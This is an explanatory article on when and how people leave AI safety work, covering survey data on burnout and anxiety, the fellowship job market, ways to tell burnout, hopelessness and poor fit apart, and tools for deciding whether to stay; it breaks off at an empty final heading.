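# When and how to leave AI safety work: burnout, poor fit and lost conviction

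## Who works in AI safety, and how many think of leaving

AI safety work is research, policy, grantmaking or support work, paid or unpaid, that aims to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. Technical researchers look for ways to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, and to detect when the systems do not. Policy staff advise governments and draft rules. Others run training programmes, choose which projects get grants, or handle contracts and payroll. Some people stop doing AI safety work because they are exhausted, cannot find a role that suits them, run out of money or no longer believe the work helps.

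The field is small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that it had about 1,100 full-time equivalents in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. Roughly 600 of the 2025 total were in technical work and 500 in non-technical work. The 2025 estimate is probably too low because it covers only organisations its author could find, and one reader thought it missed dozens.

Much of the money for AI safety work comes from philanthropy. MATS, a programme that trains newcomers under experienced AI safety researchers, says it could not run its next cohorts without donations from Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025), the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy. Governments also fund the work. Britain's AI Security Institute, which studies the capabilities and risks of advanced AI, is part of the science and technology ministry. The companies that build the most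 capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, employ their own safety researchers.

Many people entered the field through effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and argument to find the ways of doing the most good. Much of the discussion about careers therefore happens on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, and on LessWrong, an older forum about reasoning where much of the early argument over AI risk took place. Training programmes advertise and publish their results on these sites, and applicants compare notes there. People who are thinking of leaving do too, but possible employers and funders can read what they write. When MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, they gave the most weight to having worked with a candidate directly or hearing a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague, so someone with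 doubts who still needs the next job has a reason to keep quiet.

### Terms

The World Health Organization describes burnout as a syndrome that results from chronic, poorly managed stress at work. Its three parts are exhaustion, mental distance from the job or cynicism about it, and reduced professional effectiveness. The organisation classes burnout as an occupational phenomenon, not a medical condition, and applies the term only to work.

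Personal fit is how well a person is likely to do in a kind of work, given their skills, interests and circumstances. It depends more on the role than on the field. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of hiring needs from spring 2026, points out that a good research manager need not be a great researcher, so someone who fits one job poorly may fit another well. Someone who has lost conviction may be rested, talented and well paid, but no longer believes that their work, or the field's, reduces the risk it is meant to reduce.

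"Leaving" can also mean several things. A researcher who moves from a charity to a government institute has left a job but not the field. One who switches to preventing pandemics has left AI safety, but may be as committed to effective altruism as before. Another may stay in the same job but stop identifying with effective altruism. It is less clear whether a safety researcher who takes an ordinary engineering job at an AI company has left the field, and how such cases are counted affects the retention figures below.

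### What the 2026 survey can support

The most direct numbers on strain come from a survey by the team of Spencer Greenberg, who runs the self-improvement site Clearer Thinking. He presented the results in a 2026 interview with Luisa Rodriguez for 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on high-impact careers. Each question got between 60 and 110 answers, because some questions were optional and some respondents dropped out partway. Most respondents were between 25 and 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years. Besides people working on AI, the sample included people working on other existential risks (risks of human extinction or of permanently ruining humanity's prospects), on factory farming and on building the EA community.

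The median respondent picked six psychological challenges from a list. The most common was difficulty switching off from work (68%), followed by imposter syndrome, the private fear of not being good enough for one's position (60%), burnout (59%), guilt (56%) and anxiety or worry (54%). Hopelessness or depression affected 29%. Just over half (52%) said such problems hurt their effectiveness at least moderately, and 45% had at least considered cutting back or leaving.

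Very few, however, appeared to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder. Rodriguez found this surprising given the 45%, and asked whether the questionnaires had missed something. Greenberg answered that the two disorders are specific patterns, and that people can struggle a good deal without fitting either. That seems right, but the people in the worst state may also have already left, or not felt like filling in a survey. Greenberg used the word "burnout" loosely, for anything from a loss of motivation to feeling too stressed to function, so the 59% for burnout is not a count of people who meet the World Health Organization's description.

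The 45% figure can't predict how many people will leave the field. Measuring a rate of leaving requires identifying a group of people at one date and counting how many have left by a later one, and this survey did neither. It mostly missed people who had already quit, and those who chose to answer may have been unusually troubled or unusually interested in mental health.

The bias can even make a field that is losing people look healthier than one that is keeping them. If unhappy people quit within a month in one field but stay for years in another, a survey of current workers would make the first look contented and the second look close to collapse. The question also combines cutting back with leaving, so the 45% includes anyone who once thought about a four-day week. There is also sampling error, since even a perfectly random sample of 60 to 110 people would have a margin of error of about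 plus or minus 9 to 13 percentage points.

The survey supports a more modest claim, that strain and thoughts of doing less are common among people who do this kind of work and were willing to talk about it.

### The job market

Newcomers to AI safety research usually start with a fellowship, a short paid placement under a mentor. Pivotal, in London, runs for nine weeks with a cohort of about 25 and offers up to six months of further funding for strong projects. The summer 2026 round of MATS lasted twelve weeks and paid a stipend of $15,000, plus housing and meals. By its autumn round, MATS was extending more than 80% of fellows for six to twelve months, at $7,680 a month. The pay is decent for a junior researcher but temporary, and a fellow who starts in June may be applying for positions again by August.

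Getting into AI safety is hard. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and expects 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to finish such programmes in 2026. That is about twice the 2025 estimate of the whole field's full-time workforce. The comparison is rough, because it sets one year's fellows against a total headcount and some people do more than one fellowship, but it is hard to see how there could be permanent posts for that many. One applicant's log, *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), records three hours spent on the first stages for one internship, at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. The center mistakenly invited everyone to the second round, then an hour later sent rejections to those who had not reached it.

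AI safety jobs are scarce, and more money does not quickly fix this. Organisations told MATS that they have too few senior people to supervise juniors, so they hire people who need almost no supervision. Entry is also hard for people with experience in other fields. In *New talent is coming to AI safety*, 13 people with an average of 15 years in technology, law, policy and similar work called moving into AI safety the most complicated career change they had made.

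People who can't get a job in AI safety often continue as independent researchers living on grants. EA Forum users disagree somewhat about how many of them stay in the work, and mention three figures.

The first figure, that about 80% of MATS alumni are still in the field, comes from MATS itself, which had trained 446 fellows by its summer 2026 call for applications. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* says the figure covers people who took part before 2025. It is believable, but "in the field" is a broad category. When MATS surveyed its alumni in 2024, 78% were working on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. That 78% was made up of 49% who were not working independently and 29% who were, so more than a third of those working on alignment had no employer in the usual sense. MATS is also among the most prestigious programmes, and others probably place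 fewer people.

Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* reports that 21.5% of 647 fellows from nine programmes had done at least one other fellowship. Clay compiled the data by hand from LinkedIn profiles. Commenters cite the figure as a sign that people keep moving from one fellowship to another, but it only partly supports this, because it also counts fellowships done before the one in question. The share who did another one afterwards was 11.1%, or 72 people, and it differed widely between programmes, at 6.9% for MATS and 20.2% for ERA, another research fellowship. Some of the 647 were still on their fellowship when Clay looked, so the share who eventually do another is likely somewhat higher. One reader remarked that a second fellowship may just mean that a career change takes six months instead of three.

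Clay also estimated a retention rate of around 80%, but this is only weak confirmation of the MATS number. Clay used AI tools and personal judgement to decide who was working in AI safety, without a formal definition, and calls the result directional. The data also excludes people who never listed the fellowship on LinkedIn. About 30 of the fellows worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams.

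The last figure, a 17% unemployment rate, is based on three people. MATS followed up a cohort of 36 about five months after their extension ended in July 2024, and 18 replied. Six were doing independent research, four were taking PhDs and three had found no work. Unemployment across the whole cohort could have been anywhere from 8%, if everyone who did not reply had a job, to 58%, if none of them did. The qualitative findings are more useful. MATS found no clear case of a fellow who had planned to join a leading AI company and done so, though several had tried. In a separate survey of 16 fellows towards the end of the extension, most worried about how few jobs there were, and 30% to 50% raised worries such as whether they suited research at all, or whether they were taking large personal risks to enter the field. Fewer wondered whether alignment was solvable.

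### The subject or the working conditions

After Greenberg's figures appeared on the EA Forum in August 2026, commenters disagreed about what causes the strain. One compared the figures with surveys of early-career academics, which a GPT model had helped to find, and saw similar results. In an international survey by the journal *Nature*, 51% of postdoctoral researchers had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns, while 45% in Greenberg's figures had considered cutting back or leaving. Imposter feelings were frequent for 42% of a sample of Australian doctoral students, compared with 60% in Greenberg's figures. The comparison is rough because the questions do not match closely. The commenter suspected that AI safety has recreated a familiar kind of workplace, with long hours and competition for status, and that its workers prefer to blame their strain on how much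 is at stake for the world because that explanation flatters them.

A second commenter countered that academia is notorious for low pay, too many PhDs and no job security, whereas AI safety is comparatively well funded. If people in AI safety show similar distress, something else must be adding to it, and the obvious candidate is thinking about possible catastrophe every day.

The argument is valid, but it depends on AI safety jobs being reasonably secure, which the first commenter denied, citing the fellowship and MATS figures above. A postdoc's contract usually runs for years, a fellowship for weeks or months. The commenter seems right about junior researchers, so the similar totals are no longer a reason to infer a special burden. Such a burden may still exist. Greenberg gives one reason to think it does: a therapist's standard exercise of weighing the evidence for a fear does little for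 someone who has already weighed it and concluded that the danger is real. The survey cannot settle the question, especially because its sample mixes several causes. Comparing people on short grants with people in permanent posts within AI safety would be more informative.

The closest thing to such a comparison is a news story. In September 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that several staff at the AI Security Institute had taken leave or sought professional counselling because of psychological difficulties. *"Are We Making a Monster?"* (Lee Won-ji, 2026), which covers that story for the Korean newspaper *Electronic Times*, describes anxiety and exhaustion among both people who build AI and people who test it. Earlier that month Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, told the BBC that staff still at the company were frightened too, according to The News International's *AI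 staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026).

We can't work out a rate from "several", or judge a whole company from one former employee's account. But these people had salaries, so having to find the next grant does not explain their distress. The four people familiar with the institute whom Lee cites described two sources of pressure. One was the intensive testing before each new model's release, which causes the same deadline stress that auditors face. The other was watching the technology spread and improve faster than they had expected.

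## Telling burnout, hopelessness and poor fit apart

At the AI Security Institute, staff were under pressure from testing deadlines and from the technology itself, and a fix for one would do little for the other. For anyone thinking of leaving, the right remedy also depends on the cause. A month's holiday may help someone who is worn out, but it won't help someone who lacks the mathematics for the job. The causes also make each other worse. A job that fits badly is tiring, and tired people work badly and then conclude that they never suited the job. Most of the advice on telling the causes apart comes from people describing themselves, their friends or their clients, so it is more useful for guessing at the cause than for confirming it.

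### Burnout

In *You're not burning out because you're tired*, Stefan Torges (2026) describes burnout as an imbalance in which work takes more than it gives back. Besides rest, it can give back meaning, autonomy, company, a sense of accomplishment and positive feedback. On this account, one person can work 70 hours a week without burning out while another burns out on 35.

The imbalance alone usually isn't enough. Most people in a draining job start to dislike it, try to change it, and leave if they can't. Torges wanted to explain why others stay. Some have dependants or can't afford to look for another job. He thinks people in effective altruism more often stay because of identity or duty. They learn that they are responsible for solving the problems they see, and that the good they might do justifies personal sacrifice. When a manager kindly asks what the team would do without them, they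 hear that leaving would be a betrayal. The movement also rewards clever argument more than attention to one's own feelings, so its members can become very good at convincing themselves that their misery doesn't matter.

Torges spent about two years in this state. Things got a little better, then worse, then a little better, and leaving never seemed clearly right. Then one day at the office he intended to start work but could not make himself do it. For some time afterwards he could plan only about a week ahead, and taking out the bins and doing the dishes by evening felt like a lot. He spent his days on chess, videos and computer games. This kind of collapse evidently does not require a belief that the world may end, since one commenter was similarly unable to open their emails one morning while working for a homelessness charity, before they joined effective altruism.

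Torges proposes asking whether you could leave, regardless of whether you will, and treats a feeling that leaving is almost impossible as a danger signal. Another commenter suggests looking for one option besides quitting and carrying on unchanged, and taking it as a warning if you can't think of one. A third, who runs a coaching charity, recommends noting how you feel before and after each activity at work. That commenter found an hour of administration as draining as six hours of anything else. If most of the drain comes from one task or one colleague, a much smaller change than a new career may be enough.

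All this explains well why people stay in bad jobs. It explains less well what wears them out, and the post's title overstates the case. Torges draws on his own case and several conversations, and people who recovered after a short holiday have little reason to write a post about it. In *Jessica McCurdy's Shortform*, McCurdy also doubts that a hard-working culture is what burns people out. Based on about four cases, she puts more weight on uncertainty about whether a programme is worth running, internal reorganisations and neglected motivation. Neither account can rule out overwork, which is the easiest explanation to test, by working less for a while.

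One case from the summer of 2026 suggests that burnout is only partly about hours. In *What happens after we bring people into AI safety*, the EA Forum user vtran (2026) describes a fellow resident at Generator, a programme for organisers, managers and other generalists. This resident arrived well connected and fairly sure of making a major life change to work on AI safety, then burned out quickly. They moved back towards a more conventional career and dropped some of the AI safety work they had been doing before.

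Workload alone did not seem to explain it. The resident already had trouble keeping work and private life apart, and the two are hardly separate in the Bay Area, where colleagues talk about AI over lunch, housemates work on it, and evening events are about it too. Several other residents had unclear expectations and seniors who were excellent in an emergency but unreliable the rest of the time. This is ordinary bad management, which is tiring in any field. vtran notes that Generator and Constellation are both intense places and that other high-pressure fields may look much the same.

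### Constant alarm and isolation

Someone can be frightened without being burnt out, at least at first. Before the 80,000 Hours interview, Rodriguez spoke to a couple of therapists who mostly treat people working on existential risks. They described a "chronic, low-grade emergency state", in which the mind's system for detecting threats never switches off. People in this state compulsively check news sites and social media and feel that they can't slow down. The therapists said the stress can turn into burnout over the years, often through a cycle of sprinting and crashing.

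In a standard cognitive behavioural therapy exercise, a client lists the evidence for and against an anxious thought, such as the fear that a friend who didn't text back has gone off them, and often feels better. The exercise works when the fear is exaggerated, so Greenberg expects it to do little for people who have already studied the evidence on AI risk. In *6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety*, Igor Ivanov gives an example from his practice as a psychotherapist, altered to protect the client. "Bella" sees a therapist who treats her fear of AI as irrational. She comes away more anxious and feels that her therapist doesn't understand her.

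Greenberg suggests instead leaving the belief alone and looking at what the person does about it. He has a friend who flies regularly and is still terrified of flying, although facing a fear usually weakens it. The friend studies the weather reports before every trip and cancels if the forecast is doubtful, so each time he learns only that flying is safe for people who check the weather obsessively. Greenberg thinks constantly checking AI news keeps anxiety going in the same way. Rodriguez anticipated the objection that flying is safe and advanced AI may not be, and answered that reading every update doesn't make anyone safer. That is right for most readers, but a policy adviser or a model tester does need some of the news. Greenberg suggests that they rely on a few trusted sources so they can stop watching the rest.

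Taking a week away from the news is a rough way to tell alarm from burnout. If sleep and concentration return, checking the news was probably causing much of the harm. If the week is calm but the thought of work on Monday is unbearable, the job needs looking at.

Isolation makes burnout, hopelessness and poor fit harder to tell apart because it has two opposite forms. Ivanov describes "Chang", a researcher far from the main hubs, who has nobody nearby to talk to about AI and whose family listens politely and moves on. The Generator resident was surrounded by people who talked about nothing else. Moving to Berkeley might help Chang but would be bad advice for the resident. A commenter on *6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety* felt alienated only until they started a project and had people to work with, so for some newcomers the feeling may pass without treatment.

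### Hopelessness

*Burnout, depression, and AI safety*, a post on LessWrong and the EA Forum, says that burnout and depression in the field usually come from lack of hope, not overwork. People are working on something they don't expect to succeed, and they expect to die if it fails. The word "usually" is hard to reconcile with Greenberg's survey, where burnout was about twice as common as hopelessness or depression. Even if everyone who reported hopelessness also reported burnout, about half of those with burnout did not report hopelessness. But the post offers two useful checks for people who do feel hopeless.

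The first question is whether the hopelessness extends beyond AI safety. If most plans seem pointless, including ones unrelated to AI, the hopelessness is more likely a symptom of depression than its cause. If only AI safety seems hopeless, the belief about AI may be causing the low mood.

The other check is whether the loss of hope came before the low mood. If someone has given AI safety poor odds for years and was cheerful for most of that time, the belief probably didn't cause a recent slump. The same is true if they were depressed while still hopeful about the field. If they lost hope first and their mood then fell, the belief is a more likely cause.

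Both checks can mislead. A belief that AI will soon kill everyone or transform everything can affect nearly all of a person's other plans, even if they aren't depressed. Another of Ivanov's altered cases, "Alex", quit a job at a company working against ageing, believing AI would make the work irrelevant, and then wondered whether to invest, exercise or floss. By the first check Alex looks depressed, but may only be taking an argument too far. Depression can also begin with whatever a person cares about most, which in this field is likely to be AI safety. Low mood distorts memory, so old messages or a diary are better evidence of timing than recollection.

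The post also says that time off often fails. Its author knows many people who took weeks or months away and came back to the same problem, because overwork hadn't caused it. There is no count of these people, or of those a break helped. An EA Forum commenter says a well-timed holiday kept them from coming close to dropping everything, although the benefit faded fast. A break is still useful as a test. Someone who feels well within days of stopping and ill within days of returning has learned that the trouble is at work, even if they don't yet know which part of it.

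If the hopelessness does come from the work's poor odds, the post recommends first judging soberly whether the work helps. Someone who concludes that it does can then choose projects they enjoy for their own sake, spend more time with hopeful people, and picture success for one to three minutes a day. The judgment should come first because a month of picturing success can make the odds harder to judge.

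### When to see a doctor or therapist

The same post says that medication is unlikely to fix hopelessness about AI. That is not a reason to refuse or stop a prescribed drug, since a person can have both depression and a bleak view of AI, and the drug may treat the depression. Thoughts of suicide or self-harm call for urgent help from a crisis line or emergency service, whatever their apparent cause. Reasons to see a doctor include low mood or loss of interest in almost everything for most of the day over two weeks, panic attacks, weeks of bad sleep, drinking to get through the evening, and a sudden inability to work or do ordinary chores, like the one Torges had. Exhaustion that persists despite rest is another, because it can come from anaemia, thyroid disease or sleep apnoea, which need medical tests to diagnose.

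Seeing a therapist makes sense earlier, when worry keeps someone from sleeping or seeing friends, or when leaving a harmful job feels unthinkable. Torges was seeing one while he burned out, and he says it helped a bit, though it did not prevent the collapse. Given what happened to Bella, it seems sensible to ask a therapist at the start how they work with well-founded fears.

### Poor fit

A software developer in Kagoshima, in southern Japan, gave up on alignment research in March 2020 after four years and wrote a detailed account on LessWrong. The developer had a bachelor's degree in computer science with very good grades. In 2016 they became a research student at the local university, where they ran experiments on interrupting AI systems that learn by trial and error. They also spent much of that year applying for jobs and internships, and a single application could take a week. They then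 worked part-time and did programming projects meant to impress particular employers, and were turned down by an organisation called Ought.

Then Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, paid for nine months of the developer's work between January 2019 and January 2020. The developer had decided that $5,000 a month was enough to cover living expenses, social insurance and savings for periods without income. Christiano did not find the results good enough to continue the funding, and two grant funds turned the developer down. AI Safety Camp, a programme where teams try out research projects, accepted the developer for its 2020 session in Toronto and chose their proposal for one of the teams. But the developer could not find the money to live on during the session.

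Some of these obstacles, such as the lack of money for Toronto, are not evidence about the developer's ability. Kagoshima is far from the research hubs, family reasons ruled out moving, and the developer met few people who could vouch for them. Being unable to move does make them a poor fit for any job that requires being in Berkeley. The developer also wished they had had a mentor in 2016 with time for a weekly call, who would have noticed their weak grounding in machine learning and sent them to study for a year or two.

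The developer's gaps in mathematics and machine learning are harder to interpret. They studied the basics of machine learning three times and worried about forgetting them again. They may never have had enough time to use what they learned, or they may not have been interested enough to remember it. Rejected grants are ambiguous too, since a fund may turn down a promising person who has few results.

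The best evidence of poor fit is that the developer disliked keeping up with current research and did not feel made for reading papers or working on theory. They found software satisfying because it either worked or didn't, but they always doubted whether their research was useful. More money would not have changed that, but when a reader asked, the developer thought they would probably continue if they had funding, especially with a partner who liked reading papers and knew the mathematics. So they seem to have been a poor fit for solitary research, and might have done well as an engineer on somebody else's team. Another reader wished the developer had spent a year or two as a machine learning engineer anywhere and then applied to safety teams. The developer agreed, and could not remember why they had dismissed the idea.

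The developer's own diagnosis kept changing. In March 2020 they thought their big mistake was trying to produce results before studying. By December they thought the projects had perhaps been fine, but should all have been in one area, possibly programming languages, which they already liked. The developer was careful and had a full record of their own four years, yet couldn't settle the question, so a hiring manager with a two-page application is unlikely to.

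### Ruling oneself out too early

*The Alignment Community Is Culturally Broken* (2022) argues that people in alignment already hear far too often that they are not good enough. Its author had taken alignment seriously for about a year and was leaving Stanford to work on it. The piece responds to a post about buying time before advanced AI arrives. The author read that post as telling researchers below some level of ability to do something else, though one reply called this a misreading. The piece objects that people can improve, that a year is too short to know how good someone will become, and that constant hints of inadequacy are themselves a cause of burnout.

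One person who replied had been below the line and wished they had given up earlier. They now had a relaxed, well-paid job in practical machine learning, and thought a blunt warning would have spared them suffering, though they weren't sure they would have believed it. Another was given such a warning at a workshop in 2015, when a senior member of the community told them they were probably not smart enough, partly because they had avoided mathematics at school. By then they had studied mathematics and computer science for about two hours a day for almost seven months. Other senior people encouraged them, they stayed, and in 2017 the person who had given the warning admitted the mistake. The person who stayed added that they had not yet done much impressive research, so the case is better evidence that such judgments are unreliable than that this one was wrong.

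Some commenters defended filtering, arguing that medicine turns people away at every stage and that bad alignment work can do harm. If a field cannot teach its most important skills, it has to search for people who already have them. A strict filter makes sense if an exceptional researcher is worth a thousand good ones, but not if they are worth three. It also has to be accurate, because the more an exceptional person is worth, the more the field loses by rejecting one, and nobody in the discussion had a test that could identify such people early. One commenter had heard from researchers that less than six months of work is hard to evaluate and that one to two years is more realistic. By that standard, the developer's four years, of which a grant covered nine months, were barely a fair trial.

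Rejections are even weaker evidence of poor fit now that competition is so stiff. MATS accepted about 15% of applicants around 2024 and more recently 4% to 7%. *On Revolutionary Love in AI Safety* describes an online panel in May 2026 where speakers said the field urgently needed generalists. Some audience members who had just been rejected from the Generator programme grew frustrated in the chat. A programme with few places can turn away many suitable people. Feelings of inadequacy are no better a guide, since most people in Greenberg's survey had them.

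The most useful suggestion in the 2022 discussion was to look at motivation. One commenter was not much worried about people who find the work exciting but aren't yet good at it, because they may improve and enjoy themselves meanwhile. The commenter worried about people who are neither skilled nor excited and carry on out of a vague sense of obligation. Another thought that a total lack of excitement probably means the job is wrong even for someone competent. But burnout also removes excitement, so the evidence to look for is whether, before the exhaustion set in, the person ever read a paper or chased a bug late into the evening because they wanted to know the answer.

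## Deciding whether to stay

People can know what is wrong with their job and still be unable to think about leaving it. An anonymous EA Forum user both loved and hated their first job, and felt better and then worse many times. Each bad spell seemed to have its own explanation, so it took them more than a year to notice that nothing was improving overall. They liked their manager and team, and assumed the problem was with them. When other people suggested a break or a different job, they shut the idea out.

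Eventually they took a long break, still employed and intending to go back. Three or four months in, quitting still felt taboo. If asked, they would call it possible but unlikely, and they never thought about it for more than about ten seconds. Then their partner made them list things they could do instead, and it was almost immediately obvious that they wanted to quit. Months later they were still very happy with the decision.

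The list probably helped because the good things about a current job are easy to see, while the alternatives stay vague until someone names them. It is a harder test than Torges's question of whether you could leave, which a person can quickly answer yes to and then forget. But the list came after months of rest, when the author had recovered enough confidence to believe they could find other work, and it might not have helped a year earlier.

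The author also had a strong social network and enough runway, the time a person can live on savings or a grant without new income. They suspect that people who took a job for its impact and are not clearly happy tend to quit too late, but they call this speculation and tell some readers to be really careful. Those readers include people with no financial security or few friends, people prone to addiction or another lasting mental health problem that quitting could trigger, and people with so little confidence that they would not apply for anything or try anything new for months afterwards. The author also advises everyone to think for at least a few weeks before deciding, especially if they have just come back from a retreat or have talked to hardly anyone.

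With permanent posts in AI safety so scarce, a resignation can also be hard to undo.

### Levitt's coin tosses

One person who is happy to have quit can't show that people in general quit too late. In *Heads or Tails*, the economist Steven Levitt (2020) looked for better evidence by using a website that invited people stuck on a decision to settle it by tossing a virtual coin. Heads usually meant making the change, and tails meant carrying on. Levitt surveyed the participants two and six months later. The site collected 22,511 usable tosses in about a year from January 2013. Of these, 2,186 were about quitting a job, more than for any other major decision the site listed.

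People who quit differ in many ways from people who stay, so comparing the two groups' happiness would mislead. Levitt's coin toss avoids this problem because people who got heads were, on average, just like people who got tails until the toss. If they are happier six months later, the coin is the likely reason. Across major decisions, heads made people about 11 percentage points more likely to report a change. Levitt estimates that making the change raised their happiness after six months by about 2.2 points on a ten-point scale.

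The estimate for quitting a job is 5.2 points, which is too large to take literally. The coin raised the share who quit by only about seven percentage points, and the difference in average happiness between the heads and tails groups was less than 0.4 of a point. Levitt attributes all of that difference to the seven in a hundred people whose decision the coin changed, which multiplies it by about 14. This also multiplies any chance difference between the groups. The margin of error runs from under one point to almost ten, and at two months there was no clear effect.

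The participants were also unusual. Most had come through the *Freakonomics* podcast and blog, and they tended to be young, male and highly educated. Many did not answer the later surveys. Levitt checked for several biases and thought these were more likely to have exaggerated the coin's influence on decisions than its effect on happiness.

In a press notice, *Study finds people are more satisfied after quitting the status quo* (2020), Levitt's rule of thumb is to choose change when you cannot decide. This seems a reasonable tie-breaker for someone who has savings and has been stuck for months. It does not apply to people who are fairly sure they want to stay, since the experiment was about undecided people. The rule also concerns only the happiness of the person who quits, and most people in AI safety also want to know how their leaving would affect the work.

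### Sunk costs

People often stay because of the time they have already put in. Economists call this a sunk cost: it can't be recovered whether they stay or leave, so it should not affect the decision, but what they learned in that time should. The Kagoshima developer's four years in alignment were no reason to stay for a fifth, but finding out that they disliked reading papers was a good reason to try something else.

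A model of job hunting makes the difference easy to see. Dan MacKinlay (2025), in *Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone*, imagines a professional who stops work to look for a job in AI safety. The same sums apply to a fellow whose grant has run out and who is wondering whether to keep applying. They need five quantities:

- c, the yearly cost of searching, including lost pay
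- r, the number of applications per year
- p, the chance that any one application succeeds
- S, the yearly gain from the new job over the old one, counting pay, donations and the good the work does, all in dollars
- d, the discount rate, or how quickly the value of future years shrinks. Someone who expects AI to change everything in a little over three years might use 0.3.

A year of searching produces r × p offers on average. An offer brings in S every year from then on, which discounting reduces to a total of S / d. The search is worth its cost, on average, as long as r × p × S / d is greater than c. Setting the two equal and solving for p gives the break-even chance per application:

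p* = (c × d) / (r × S)

To take an example with invented numbers, suppose searching costs $60,000 a year, the discount rate is 0.3, the person makes 12 applications a year and the job would be worth an extra $50,000 a year. Each application then costs $5,000 and a job is worth about $167,000 in total, so applying is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 3%. At exactly 3%, six months of searching gives about a 16% chance of an offer, so a search can be worth making even though it will probably fail.

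Suppose the person starts with an estimate of 1 in 20 and lowers it to 1 in (20 + n) after n rejections. After 13 rejections the estimate is 1 in 33, just above the threshold. The 14th lowers it to 1 in 34, or 2.9%, so it is time to stop. By then they have searched for 14 months and spent $70,000. That $70,000 is not in the formula, because c is only the cost of searching from now on, but the rejections affect the decision by lowering p. In practice, someone who keeps reaching the final interview has less reason to lower the estimate than someone who never gets a reply.

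The answer depends heavily on S, which is mostly a guess. If the job were worth an extra $25,000 a year, the threshold would be 6%, and someone who started at 5% should not have begun. The cost of searching is easier to change. Someone who applies in the evenings while still employed loses almost no pay, so even poor odds justify a few applications. MacKinlay recommends trying this before resigning.

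The formula treats applications as independent, which MacKinlay thinks is optimistic. A person who doesn't suit one job probably doesn't suit similar ones. With 14 independent applications, each with a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one offer is 51%. If the 5% is uncertain, as in the example, the chance falls to 42%. For the same reason, rejections from research teams are good evidence about research jobs but much weaker evidence about policy or operations jobs.

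A bigger problem is that if the person had not taken the job, somebody else would have. S should therefore include only their counterfactual impact, the difference between what they achieve and what the other hire would have achieved. The size of that gap depends on how much applicants differ. In MacKinlay's version with fairly similar applicants, it stays the same however many people apply. For "Alice", his imaginary software engineer, it is too small to make up for $78,000 a year in lost pay and donations. If a few applicants are vastly better than the rest, being hired from a large pool is evidence of being one of them, and the gap can be large enough to justify the pay cut. Nobody has measured which case is closer to the truth. Until someone does, MacKinlay suggests that people like Alice consider donating instead. She could give an AI safety organisation the $25,000 or so that her six-month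 search would cost.

When a junior researcher resigns from a post that many others wanted, the field loses only the difference between their work and their successor's. That should relieve some of the guilt that keeps people in bad jobs. It offers less relief to senior people who supervise others, because they are much harder to replace.

### Doubting that the work helps

The discussion so far has assumed that the job does some good. Someone who has lost conviction doubts that, so being good at the job doesn't reassure them. The checks for hopelessness are worth doing before weighing the arguments about whether the work helps.

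In 2026 a former employee of an EA organisation argued on LessWrong against trying to change the world on a large scale. They had joined straight from college and worked with governments on projects that cost tens of millions of dollars. They quit in the month that FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed. Its founder, who was later convicted of fraud, had been a major EA donor. Around the same time, people close to them became depressed at the thought that investment in AI safety had mainly sped up AI. The writer now refuses to aim for a big impact unless certain it will be positive, and thinks nobody can be certain of that.

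The writer says they left because they were burned out and disillusioned, and that they felt vaguely guilty for years afterward. The guilt lifted after a friend remarked that people who take AI risk seriously should perhaps stop working on AI. An argument that someone first hears years after a decision, and that makes them feel better about it, deserves extra checking, but it could still be right.

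One commenter thought the post had conflated two claims. Some people in AI safety may be doing harm and ought to stop, but it doesn't follow that everyone else needs to be certain about the effects of their work, which is a very demanding standard. Nobody can be certain about the effects of leaving either, so requiring certainty gives no clear reason to prefer leaving unless harm from acting is worse than harm from standing aside.

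Another commenter compared the writer's rule, softened to "reasonably certain", with acting whenever the expected value is positive, meaning that the probability-weighted average of the possible outcomes is good. The expected-value rule does more good if people are too gloomy as often as they are too hopeful. The commenter still leaned towards caution in AI safety, because a project can run for years before anyone finds out whether it helps. The people on it also have friends at AI companies, read what those companies' staff write, and hear more arguments for building AI than against it, so their mistakes are likely to lean one way. The commenter recommended smaller actions whose benefits should be visible fairly soon, so that a wrong idea fails early.

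Someone deciding whether to stay can write down what should change within six months if the project is working, then check at the end of that time. Some important research takes years to produce results and can't pass such a test, so failing it is a reason to look more closely at the project before deciding to quit.

A third reply was that when careful people withdraw, they leave AI to those willing to take the biggest risks. This is a strong reason to stay for someone who can block a dangerous decision. It is weaker for most junior staff, because another keen applicant would probably replace them. People can also use the argument to defend nearly anything, including building a dangerous system before a rival does.

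Another commenter pointed out that people can leave EA to be happier without having to say that EA is wrong. Knowing that would have spared the writer some years of guilt.

Sometimes people lose faith in their colleagues more than in the work. One EA Forum user came to believe that many people around them mainly wanted money, power and a very long life. They left every group chat connected with effective altruism and ended many friendships, and afterwards their shoulders were less tense and their hands stopped shaking. A commenter objected that most people in the movement don't work on AI, and that nearly all those who work directly on its other causes accept low salaries. The relief is good evidence that this person needed to get away from that circle, but it isn't evidence about whether alignment research reduces risk. Someone else in their position might keep the job and avoid the social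 events.

Another former AI safety worker argued in 2024 that people should put ending their own suffering first. They say that a person can permanently stop suffering, citing the Buddha and their own experience. If so, the only good reason to delay is that working on AI safety now will prevent more suffering than the delay causes. That might be true if working on AI safety for the next ten years would certainly avert extinction. It is less likely if no one person's work will change whether the problem gets solved.

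Even if such a complete end to suffering is possible, the argument only works if people have to choose between pursuing it and working on AI safety. The author also doubts that they do, having pursued both during the same years, and says that others could do AI safety as a day job. So the argument supports making time for meditation or therapy, and perhaps working fewer hours, but it doesn't show that anyone should resign. It does raise a fair question, again about counterfactual impact, of how much one person's work changes the outcome.

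### Whether alignment research sped up AI

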